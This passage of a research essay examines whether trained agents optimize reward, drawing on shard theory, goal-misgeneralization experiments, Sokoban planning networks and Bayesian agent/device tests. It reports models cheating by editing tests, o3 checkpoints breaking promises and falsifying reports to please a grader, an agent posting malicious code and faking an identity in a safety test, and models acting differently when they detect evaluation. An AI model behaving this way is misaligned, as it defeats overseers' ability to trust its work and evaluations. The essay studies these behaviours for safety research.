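This has a testable consequence for IRL. Suppose the robot will go ten metres out of its way for a can it sees, but not for one it knows is ten metres away around a corner. A fixed reward per can, minus a penalty for distance, can't predict both choices. An observer could fit the behaviour by letting the reward depend on whether the can was visible when the robot set off. The more such conditions the observer has to add, the closer the reward comes to a list of the robot's responses. If a few conditions are enough, the recovered reward still summarizes something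 real about the robot's behaviour.

Turner has since become less attached to reasoning about which shards will form. In a later comment on the essay, he says he expects the most important AI systems to be language models with tools, and doubts that the networks themselves will be agents in the relevant sense.

### Agents that plan

Turner limits his argument mainly to policy-gradient methods that do not use a model of the environment. Model-based agents, by contrast, learn to predict the consequences of their actions, including the reward, and choose the plan with the highest predicted reward. They therefore use something like a reward function in each decision.

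Turner accepts this for AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. He doubts that AIXI resembles anything real training will produce. He also doubts that a network combined with a limited search over future moves would become a reward optimizer. He suspects that whether it would depends on how much of the system's computation goes into search.

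Model-based agents are the most promising case for IRL, because they contain an objective to recover. But that objective is the agent's prediction of reward, which can be wrong. A predictor trained on the red-door mazes might assign a high reward to any red object, and even perfect IRL would recover that mistaken prediction.

### Selection for high reward

Critics of Turner's view often argue that training selects for policies that earn more reward, and that a policy that works out what earns reward and then does it should earn a lot. Turner answers that training selects equally for anything correlated with reward, as redness was in the red-door mazes. He adds that evolution selected for the spread of genes without producing animals that care about spreading their genes.

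This shows that selection alone doesn't determine whether a trained policy seeks reward, but reward-seeking may still have an advantage over the alternatives. One possible advantage is that it applies to more tasks. Working out what the grader rewards is useful in every task that has a grader, while reaching red objects is useful in just one set of mazes. Turner wrote in 2022 that a broad curriculum might reinforce thoughts about reward from many tasks at once, while each task reinforced its own skills only narrowly.

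*Physics of RL*, a blog post from March 2026, turns the idea into a toy model. On each attempt at a task, the model either reasons about reward or relies on a skill specific to that task. Either route can eventually reach a perfect score, and each improves faster the more the model uses it. Let $p$ be the probability of the reward-seeking route, and let $s_R$ and $s_L$ be the average scores of the reward-seeking and local routes. For a single task, the policy-gradient rule changes the log-odds of reward-seeking, on average, in proportion to

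$$p(1-p)(s_R - s_L)$$

If reward-seeking scores 0.6 and the local skill scores 0.4, this push is about 25 times weaker when $p$ is 1% than when it is 50%. A rare strategy therefore spreads slowly. Meanwhile, the local skill gets almost all the practice, and it may come to score as well as reward-seeking before reward-seeking becomes common. On one task, reward-seeking takes over only if it starts with a large enough advantage or improves quickly enough.

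Training on more tasks changes the outcome because learning transfers between them. A habit of thinking about the grader can carry over from mazes to sonnets more easily than skill at mazes can. In the post's simulations, reward-seeking eventually prevails if the tasks are diverse enough, and the rarer it is at the start, the more diverse they must be. This relationship is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

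The result depends on the assumptions that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as direct skills do. The model also treats the two routes as separate, so getting better at a task directly doesn't help a policy that reasons about reward, which the post acknowledges is unrealistic. One reader objected that arithmetic also generalizes across tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Diverse training should favour any broadly useful skill, so the model makes reward-seeking more plausible without showing that it is likely.

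A model's starting point also affects what it learns. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer dynamics", in which the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it tries first. So it might take quite different recovered rewards to explain two models trained on the same reward.

### Reward optimization and specification gaming

Turner's original argument has a weak point when applied to language models. He reasoned that reward could become a system's main goal only if the system started seeking it early in training, when it wouldn't yet know what reward was. But a language model has read a great deal about reward, graders and reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins. If it sometimes thinks about what will score well, training can strengthen those thoughts by the process Turner described.

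In December 2025 he withdrew that part of the argument, and he now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. Besides the models' prior knowledge, he gives two other reasons. Pretraining text often portrays advanced AI systems as reward maximizers, and a model that identifies itself as one may act like one. He also thinks it would be easy to make a language model prioritize reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

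However, Turner rejects the common view that cheating by language models has already refuted his essay. He distinguishes two behaviors that people call "reward hacking". In reward optimization, a system tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the code that computes it. In specification gaming, it finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well, such as hard-coding the answers that a program's tests expect. He thinks nearly all the observed cases are specification gaming, which his essay never ruled out.

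Olli Järviniemi praised the 2022 essay in a review and agrees that models don't optimize reward by definition, but he counts cheating on tests by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a real example of reward-seeking. He also complains that "maximizing reward" has no single clear meaning. The disagreement is partly about words, but also about whether such a model would stop cheating if it learned that cheating no longer affected its score.

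Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, instead distinguishes reward-hacking from reward-seeking. Reward-hacking means taking actions that earn high reward but that the designers didn't intend. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what would earn high reward and acting on the answer. A well-known game-playing agent that steered its boat in circles to collect points was reward-hacking but not reward-seeking, because it had no concept of reward. A language model that considers hard-coding the tests, but decides against it because a grader would probably notice, is reward-seeking without reward-hacking. Other models do both or neither.

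The boat's behaviour fits its training reward very well, even though the boat had no knowledge of reward. The cautious language model produces the same code as an honest one, so an IRL method given only the code would return the same reward for both and miss the difference that an auditor most wants to know about.

Turner cites an experiment by Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic as evidence that models rarely try to optimize the reward signal itself. The researchers led a Claude model through increasingly serious forms of cheating, then gave it the chance to modify its own reward function. By Turner's count, it did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials, even though the setting was meant to encourage tampering. This is weaker evidence about reward optimization in general, because a system could choose every action for the sake of reward without tampering with the code. Turner grants that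 nobody has a reliable test for whether a model is optimizing reward. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might be using "reward" loosely, copying how AI systems talk in its training data, or treating reward as a means to something else.

Turner has nevertheless made a falsifiable prediction about systems that must choose between getting more reward without completing the task and completing the task without getting more reward. He would be wrong if someone published a system that chose the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and tried to influence the reward signal itself. This behaviour would have to come from ordinary reinforcement learning, without instructions or demonstrations that taught the system to maximize reward.

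### Reward-seeking in language models

The most direct test so far comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. The researchers define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. They measure it by changing the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards.

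The researchers first generate thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the automated grader prefers one thing and another authority prefers the opposite. For example, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. They train one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies then write code, and the researchers compare how often each uses double quotation marks. The second authority is necessary because a model that learns only the grader's preference might assume that users share it, and follow it for their sake.

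The method mostly worked on models that the researchers had trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. The exception was the user-pleasing model, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four kinds of coding task.

They then applied it to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model became more likely to side with the grader during the run, whichever other authority the grader conflicted with. Its choices between two non-grader authorities changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

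In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. A late checkpoint broke it 87% and 9% of the time, respectively. The gap also widened in a second test, in which the model could complete its task only by falsifying reports.

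This is hard to explain if reinforcement learning produces only fixed responses. A habit of breaking or keeping promises would make both copies of the late checkpoint behave similarly, whereas the rule "do what the grader rewards" would make them behave differently, as they did. Højmark and colleagues found something similar in a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until it learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the cheating one. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the model had apparently learned something broader than that trick. The increase was much smaller for another model, Kimi K2.5, from 2 points in the original to 15 in a cheating version.

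The results don't meet the conditions of Turner's prediction. The o3 checkpoints didn't tamper with their reward, and the promise-breaking model both finished its task and pleased the grader. The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and training on the documents might have changed the models in unintended ways. But the evidence still counts against a stronger version of the learned-responses view, in which beliefs about reward play little part in what trained models do.

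An IRL method could easily misread these models. Under Boltzmann rationality, the log-odds of one action over another are $\beta$ times the difference in their values. The late checkpoint's 87% corresponds to log-odds of about +1.9 in favour of breaking the promise, and its 9% to about −2.3. An observer who assumed that rewards depend only on what the model does would infer a reward for breaking the promise in one copy and for keeping it in the other. Yet both copies started as the same network, and a single reward for pleasing the grader accounts for both. To recover that reward, the observer would have to let it depend on the model's beliefs about the grader and observe the model under different beliefs.

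Even then, the recovered reward might hold only in some settings. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input. The same model might reason about graders in coding tasks and follow simpler habits of pleasing the user in conversation. In shard theory's terms, pursuing the grader's approval could itself be a shard. Their method also can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to keep some other goal from being trained away. A reward for approval would fit both models while a grader was present, but the two could behave differently once it was gone.

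Some evidence also comes from inside the networks. In a review of other models, Højmark and colleagues describe Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents environments differently depending on whether they are easy or hard to cheat in. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. This bears on the mechanism reading because it suggests the model used the representation to choose its actions, but it doesn't show that the model ranks all its options by expected reward. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in August 2026 that agents which had broken out of an OpenAI test seemed mainly to be trying to learn how they were scored.

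Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training language models on human ratings, said in a November 2026 lecture that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) connects his warning to the concern that this technique rewards models for high scores, which is different from teaching them to help people. Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

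Christiano's warning is a forecast that doesn't depend on models being reward optimizers in Turner's sense. His main example was a Claude agent that posted malicious code during a safety test, then created a false identity to persuade the software's maintainer to accept it. As Field describes it, the agent was pursuing the challenge the testers had set. A recovered reward for completing assigned tasks by any available means would describe this behaviour without including a term for reward or graders.

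Another of Christiano's observations is more of a problem for IRL. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports him saying that AI systems can recognize when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator is looking for. If an auditor records behaviour from such tests, IRL may accurately describe how the model acts when it treats a situation as a test, but that description may fail in other situations.

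## What do trained agents do when their environment is changed?

An auditor who watches a system in only one kind of situation can't tell whether it has a goal or just a habit that serves the goal in that situation. If a policy maximizes a reward, changing what its actions lead to, or how much the results are worth, should shift its choices to those that now earn the most reward, whereas a habit should persist until further training removes it.

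### Devaluation and intervention tests

Psychologists who study animal learning use a procedure called outcome devaluation. A rat learns to press a lever for food. Away from the lever, the experimenter then makes the food unpleasant, for instance by pairing it with a drug that causes nausea. When the rat returns, the lever no longer delivers anything, so the rat can't learn by pressing that the lever leads to food it now dislikes. If it presses less than a rat that still likes the food, its pressing depended on the food's value, but if it presses just as much, the pressing was a habit. Moderately trained rats typically press less, while heavily trained rats often carry on, so the same behaviour can become a habit as training continues.

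Devaluation changes how much an outcome is worth. An experimenter can also change which action produces the outcome. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this second kind of change to define agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects.

In their example, a mouse starts on the middle of three icy squares and can go left or right. It slips 25% of the time and ends up on the side it didn't choose. The cheese is on the right with 90% probability, so going right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and going left gets it 30% of the time.

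Suppose the experimenter either moves the cheese, so that it is on the left 90% of the time, or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse ends up on the side opposite the one it chose 75% of the time. After either change, going left gets the cheese 70% of the time. A mouse that wants cheese, and knows what has changed, will go left in both cases. A mouse that wants to be on the right-hand square will go left only on the slipperier ice, and a mouse with a habit of going right will keep going right. The two changes together distinguish between three explanations that fit the original behaviour equally well.

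The mouse has to know about the change, perhaps by learning it over repeated trials. Kenton and colleagues conclude from this condition that a trained network is generally not an agent, which is awkward for anyone auditing one. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold. The thermostat alone is therefore not an agent, but the thermostat together with its designer is, because the designer would have built it differently for a cooler. Similarly, reinforcement learning would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy has frozen weights and generally won't adapt. On this view the agent is the training process, and an auditor who applies IRL to the finished network is studying what that process produced.

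This seems too strict for many networks, because a network with frozen weights can still behave differently when its input changes. If a network's input shows the whole maze, moving the cheese changes that input. A language model's prompt can include a notice that the rules are new. A frozen network can't adapt to a change that doesn't affect its input, but most experiments so far have used changes that do.

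### Goal misgeneralization in video games

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents that kept their skills in a new environment but used them to pursue something other than the training reward. In the best-known demonstration, an agent plays CoinRun, a video game in which it starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and went competently to the end of the level.

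This rules out the training reward as a description of the agent's behaviour, but several others still fit. The agent might have been heading for the wall or just moving right. The researchers tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which favours "move right".

It is less clear that moving right is a goal in any useful sense. A reward for progress to the right predicts much the same behavior as the rule "go right and avoid whatever is in the way", and the rule is just as short. The two would predict different behavior in a level where the agent had to go left first to get further right.

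The permeable wall also revealed a mismatch between the agent's policy and its critic, the component that estimates future reward and guides updates to the policy during training. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. An auditor who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would therefore have wrongly expected the agent to stop at the wall.

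More varied training greatly reduced the problem. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replicated the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could handle coins anywhere. The original agent seems to have moved right because its training had not distinguished moving right from fetching coins.

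Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues comes close to a devaluation test. An agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test reversed this ratio, so half the keys were worthless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. A reward for collecting keys predicts most of this behaviour better than the training reward does, although chasing the pictures looks more like a response to a visual cue.

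The team also trained agents to find cheese that was always in or near the top-right corner of a maze. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) took one of these networks, which had trained with cheese in the top-right five-by-five region, and tested it with the cheese elsewhere. In about 5,000 mazes with a fork where one path led to the cheese and the other to the corner, the network reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

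Its choices were partly predictable. Always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model was right 82.4% of the time using the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese and both the straight-line and walking distances from the fork to the cheese. The straight-line distance from the fork helped predict the choices even after the researchers controlled for walking distance.

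This is a problem for any simple reward. If the network were maximizing a reward for cheese, discounted by the time needed to reach it, only the walking distance should matter. Cheese just behind a wall may be a long walk away, yet its nearness made the network more likely to go for it. This is what shard theory would lead one to expect, as in the example of the can around the corner. (Turner supervised the study.)

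Mini and colleagues also found 11 channels, or grids of activations, halfway through the network that tracked the position of the cheese. When they replaced the activations in these channels with ones recorded from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Setting a single activation to a high value often sent the network to the matching spot in the maze, though this worked less well for spots far from the route to the corner.

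So the network represents the location of the cheese and uses it to choose moves, but the cheese influences its choice only under some conditions. An IRL method could return a reward with one term for the cheese and another for the corner. That reward would summarize fairly well where the network goes, but it would omit much of what determines whether the network goes to the cheese or the corner.

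### Planning inside Sokoban networks

The work on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, is evidence against describing all trained policies as collections of learned attractions, although the maze results might suggest that description. A player who simply moves boxes towards targets will soon get one stuck, and each new level has a different layout.

Bush and colleagues, who decoded planned routes from a network that plays Sokoban, count a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. To test whether plans influenced the network's actions, they built 200 levels in which the player could take a short route or a long one. They then edited the network's activations to mark the short route as unused and to point the player towards the long one. The network solved the level by the long route 90% to 99% of the time, depending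 on which layer they edited, compared with about 30% for random edits of similar size. Edits to a box's planned route worked 56% to 81% of the time, also well above the random baseline.

The network's plans also improved when the researchers made it wait five steps before moving. Over those steps, the plan they could decode from it became a steadily better match for what it later did. They also show examples of the network forming plans in levels with extra boxes and in levels where walls appear or disappear, which a fixed response to familiar scenes wouldn't explain.

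Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a related network in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They could predict its actions about 50 steps ahead from its internal plan. At the start of a level, the network sometimes "paced" in cycles, which gave it extra computation before it committed to a move. Training had encouraged this pacing.

IRL could easily produce a wrong explanation of this behaviour. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, and walking in a circle leaves the puzzle unchanged. An observer who sees only the board would have to treat the pacing as a mistake or infer that pacing is itself rewarded. The useful change happens in the network's activations, which are not part of the state that IRL normally uses.

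A follow-up paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), describes how the plans form. Certain channels each stand for a direction, and high activation at a square means that a box there will move in that direction. The network starts path segments at the boxes and targets and extends them one square at a time until they meet. Walls produce negative activation, which spreads back along a path and removes it so another can take its place. When two paths compete, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%.

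Because the researchers understood the mechanism, they could adapt the network to a larger board. It had trained only on ten-by-ten boards, but it solved a forty-by-forty board after they multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4.

They call the network a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained system that itself optimizes for an objective. However, the objective they found differs from the training reward. The path channels don't represent the penalty for each step. The network usually takes the shorter of two paths because the shorter one connects the box to the target sooner and then suppresses the longer one. The researchers used this mechanism to make the network take the longer path.

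In ordinary levels, an IRL method would probably recover a reward for boxes on targets with a small penalty per step, and that reward would predict the network's moves well. But the intervention shows that the apparent penalty is a side effect of how fast paths grow, so a recovered reward can predict accurately even if the network doesn't represent every term in it. The result is also the best evidence so far that a network trained without a built-in planner can search for ways to reach an outcome.

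The network's flexibility also has limits. Its weights encode where each move leads, so if someone secretly swapped "left" and "right", it would presumably keep extending its plans as before and fail Kenton and colleagues' test for that kind of change.

### A language model in a grid world

Language models can read a description of a rule change, so they should adapt more easily. Arghal and colleagues tested this with gpt-oss-20b in grid worlds. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time to reach a goal square. The grids ranged from 7 to 15 squares across and from completely open to maze-like. The researchers generated ten grids for each combination of size and wall density, ran the model ten times on each, and compared its moves with the shortest routes.

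The share of the model's moves that were optimal fell as the task became harder, from 100% on open grids to 66.6% in the densest mazes.

The researchers then reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, transposed them, and swapped the start and goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on any performance measure. So the model wasn't relying on a preference for, say, goals in the top-right corner, as the maze network partly did. But the result doesn't show that the model plans, because a rule such as "step towards the goal unless a wall is in the way" would work equally well in a rotated grid. That rule would do perfectly on open grids and badly in mazes, which is roughly the pattern Arghal and colleagues found.

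A locked door is a harder test for such a rule, since the agent may have to move away from the goal to fetch the key. The model succeeded in every run, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. However, the prompt explained what keys and doors do, and fetching a key to open a door is common in games.

Next, the researchers removed the door and left the key, which now had no use. This devalued the key in a way the agent could observe. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it closer to the key. However, only about 3% of its moves were non-optimal, and up to half of the possible moves on an open grid bring the agent closer to any given object.

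A third design gives clearer evidence that the key attracted the model. The grid had two equally short paths to the goal, one of which had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, while an agent indifferent to the key would pick it up in about half. The model reached the goal slightly less often than in a matching grid without the key (71.4% of runs against 75.5%), but with only about 100 pairs of runs, that gap could easily be due to chance. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that the instructions don't fully suppress this association.

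The agent could be a maximizer with a flaw or a set of heuristics that usually agree with the goal. One way to make this distinction precise is to assume that the key has a small reward of its own and that each run is a single noisy choice between a route with the key and one without. When the paths were equal, the agent chose the key 67.3% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.72. This measures the key's value relative to the noise. With the door gone, the agent picked up the key 17% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of −1.59. The detour would therefore have to lower the route's value by about 2.3 in the same units.

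Two numbers can always fit two observations, so this fit is not yet evidence for the reward. But the reward does predict that the model will become less likely to fetch the key, at a steady rate, as the detour gets longer, and that the same two numbers will work in new grids. If both predictions hold, the model is well described as a somewhat flawed maximizer of a reward for reaching the goal plus a small reward for keys. If the key's pull instead depends on how near it looks, as the cheese's does for the maze network, the observer will have to keep adding conditions, and a list of heuristics will describe the model better. The published results can't settle which description is right. A single reward already predicts almost everything the model does in open grids and simple errands, but the case for one is much weaker in dense mazes.

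Mistakes can also come from false beliefs. To look for them, Arghal and colleagues trained probes on the model's activations to decode what it represented at each square. A small neural-network probe identified about 70% of squares correctly, while a linear probe identified 39.1% on grids 11 squares wide. The decoded maps were coarse, placing the model and the goal within about two squares of their true positions on average and showing walls poorly.

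The researchers then compared the model's moves with these decoded maps. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% were right on the decoded one. This suggests that the model sometimes chose good moves toward the goal based on a slightly inaccurate representation of the grid. Some of the matches must be luck, since more than one direction is often optimal. Overall, the real grid predicted about 87% of the model's moves, compared with 82.5% for the decoded maps.

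The probes also provided some evidence of plans. A decoder could predict the model's next move 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% of the time afterwards. Before reasoning, the decoder could predict the first five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The map became harder to decode after reasoning, so the model's activations seem to shift from representing the layout of the grid towards representing the next move.

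Unlike the Sokoban studies, this one couldn't show that the model uses these representations. Editing the model's activations changed its moves only when the edits covered every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. The model also navigated worse when fog hid the unexplored parts of the grid, running into walls and heading for known dead ends. Even GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, backtracked needlessly.

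### What changing the environment can reveal

In theory, an experimenter with enough control over the environment can identify an agent's reward almost completely. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two reasons why behaviour fails to identify a reward. Some rewards differ only in their units or by a constant, so they lead to the same choices in every environment, and Amin and Singh consider this harmless. Other rewards lead to the same choices in the environments the observer has seen but would lead to different choices elsewhere, and further experiments can separate these.

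Their procedure works for rewards that depend only on the state. The experimenter pairs up states and lets the agent stay in one or switch to the other. Repeating this with the states the agent chooses finds the best state overall, and the same method finds the worst. For each remaining state, the experimenter then lets the agent choose between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent gives that state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. Because many of these tests can run in one environment, the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. About 20 environments would be enough to measure the rewards of 100 states to within 0.01.

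This requires an agent that behaves optimally in every environment, keeps the same reward across them, and understands how each one works. The experimenter must also be able to make any action lead to any state. Trained networks rarely meet these conditions. The CoinRun agent, for example, has never encountered a gamble between two states, so its response to one would reflect its training more than its preferences.

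The procedure also assumes that a reward exists. It would assign equal reward to the pacing robot's two rooms, because the robot always leaves each for the other. More experiments can't refute the assumption, since a constant reward fits any behaviour, but they can rule out every non-constant reward on states. If they do, the agent is either indifferent between all states or not maximizing a reward on states.

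Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who can only build walls in a ten-by-ten maze. An agent that always heads for one square might also care about another square on the way, and the experimenter can find this out only with a maze where the two squares are in different directions. In their simulations, one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Even the best method that used a single maze had an error greater than 5.

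Bellot and colleagues calculate what an agent's past behaviour can rule out in a new environment when the experimenter can't test the agent there. In their example of the medical AI with the 40% and 60% treatments, the new patients' blood pressure is fixed. In the old data, 40% of patients had that blood pressure naturally. The stronger treatment worked for all of them and the weaker one for half, which gives the stronger treatment an advantage of 0.2 across the whole population.

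The other 60% have never had that blood pressure, so the data don't show how they would respond. At worst, the weaker treatment would cure all of them and the stronger treatment none, a difference of −0.6. The AI might therefore believe that the stronger treatment is worse by as much as 0.4. An observer can rule out a choice only when its known disadvantage is larger than the share of unseen cases. Here the known disadvantage is 0.2 and the unseen share is 0.6, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

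Watching the AI in more environments narrows these bounds, which is a good reason to run intervention tests. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the observer knows only that something will change, not how, no amount of earlier data can rule out any choice the AI might make.

All of this assumes that the observer knows the AI's goal. The AI may instead have learned its own idea of health, which agrees with the medical marker at least 90% of the time when the marker shows a healthy patient. The worst case for the stronger treatment then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's goal relates to the marker, the worst case falls to −1, the lowest possible value, and the old data can't be used to predict which treatment the AI will choose.

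## How does the Bayesian test tell an agent from a device?

An observer who can't change a system's environment can still compare two descriptions of its past behavior, one in which it pursues a goal and one in which it follows a set of rules. Bayes' rule turns this comparison into a number, which depends on the goals and rules the observer considers. Adding just one goal can reverse the result.

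### Dennett's intentional stance

The idea behind the test comes from philosophy. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) describes three ways to predict the moves of a chess computer. The physical stance means working from the physics of its circuits, which is possible in principle but hopelessly slow. The design stance means working from its program, assuming that it runs as designed. The intentional stance means working out the best move, given the rules and aims of chess, and expecting the computer to make it. Even in 1971, Dennett thought the best chess computers were too complex for their own designers to predict from the program, so an opponent's best hope was the intentional stance.

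The intentional stance also correctly predicts the behaviour of things that nobody would call agents. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes a lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but we already knew that it would, and we chose the belief and the desire to fit. With the chess computer, however, the intentional stance gives us predictions that we have no other practical way of making.

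Dennett holds that an observer is free to choose a stance, but that how well the stance predicts is an objective fact. Rajcic and Søgaard base their scepticism about measuring goals partly on the same account, since several intentional descriptions of a system can predict equally well. Dennett accepts that this can happen, but he regards it as an objective fact too.

### Agents and devices as mixtures

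In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare agents and devices numerically. They describe a device by a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent by the function it optimizes. They match devices to Dennett's physical stance and leave out his design stance. However, the devices in their experiments follow rules such as "turn when there is a wall ahead", which seem closer to the design stance than to the physical stance.

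The experiments take place on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A triangle moves up, down, left or right, and the observer calculates how probable its moves were under each description.

A device responds to a context, which consists of the kind of cell in front of it (a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons) and its own last move. This makes 24 contexts. A deterministic device has one fixed move for each, so there are $4^{24}$ such devices, or about 280 trillion. The observer doesn't pick the best one. Instead, they average over all possible move probabilities in every context, with equal weight on each. Let $T_c$ be the number of times context $c$ came up, and $T_{c,i}$ the number of times the triangle then made move $i$. The average is

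$$M_d = \prod_{c} \frac{3!\,\prod_i T_{c,i}!}{(T_c+3)!}$$

This is equivalent to predicting each move from earlier moves in the same context. On the first visit to a context, every move has probability 1/4. If the triangle makes the same move each time, the probability of that move rises to 2/5 on the second visit and 1/2 on the third.

An agent has one of the four balloons as its goal. For each balloon, the observer works out the best moves from every square. The agent then follows an ε-greedy policy, which means that it makes one of the best moves with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and one of the others with probability $\varepsilon$. Unlike a Boltzmann-rational agent, it is as likely to make a large mistake as a small one. The observer doesn't know $\varepsilon$, so they average over all values from 0 to 1. If $T^+$ of the $T$ moves were among the best for goal $u$, the result is

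$$\pi_u = \frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{T^+}} \prod_{k=1}^{T} \frac{1}{n_k}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of best moves available at step $k$ if the agent made one of them, and the number of other moves if it didn't. Averaging $\pi_u$ over the four goals gives the agent mixture, $M_g$.

The observer starts with equal odds on the two descriptions, so Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{path}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

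Averaging stops the more flexible description from winning automatically. Among 280 trillion devices, at least one will fit almost any short path perfectly, but the average also includes all the others, most of which fit it badly. Each new context on the path divides $M_d$ by four, because the observer has no experience of it yet. For the agent description, the choice among four goals divides the result by four at most once, and the observer estimates a single error rate for the whole path. The agent description therefore tends to win when a path passes through many contexts on its way to one place, while the device description tends to win when the system keeps doing the same few things in the same few contexts.

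### Results on the grid

Orseau and colleagues report negative log likelihoods, the natural logarithms of these probabilities with the sign reversed. The scores are measured in nats, and lower is better. Each nat of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
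| Winding route to a balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Following walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Changing goals midway, agent may switch goals | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| The same path, agent may not switch goals | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |
| Random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

A triangle that circles a two-by-two square meets only four contexts. With about six visits to each, the formula gives about 4.4 nats per context, or about 18 in total, which matches the reported score. Guessing uniformly among four moves for 25 steps would score 34.7, and treating the circling triangle as an agent does worse than that.

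The straight path favours an agent by about 940 to 1. The winding path took 66 steps where 36 would have been enough, yet it favours an agent by nearly 100,000 to 1. A long and varied route is hard to predict from the cell ahead and the last move, and this outweighs the triangle's mistakes. The odds therefore don't measure how well a system pursues its goal.

When the triangle moves at random, the test gives a 92% probability that it is a device. But guessing uniformly would have scored 138.6, better than both descriptions and ahead of the device by about 20 to 1. The test can't conclude that the moves are random because it assumes that every path comes from one of the two mixtures.

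The result for the path with a change of goal depends heavily on what the observer assumes about agents. On this path, the triangle headed for one balloon but turned towards another before reaching the first. If agents must keep one goal, the odds favour a device by about a trillion to 1. Orseau and colleagues then allowed the agent to change goals, with a probability of $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$, because people often change their minds partway through a task. With this change, the odds for the same path favour an agent by about 700 trillion to 1.

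The experimenters chose all these paths and steered the triangle along them. People would readily call most of the paths purposeful or mechanical, so the results show that the formula agrees with intuition in clear cases. The experiments included no trained network and provide no error rate for unclear cases.

### Scoring the pacing robot

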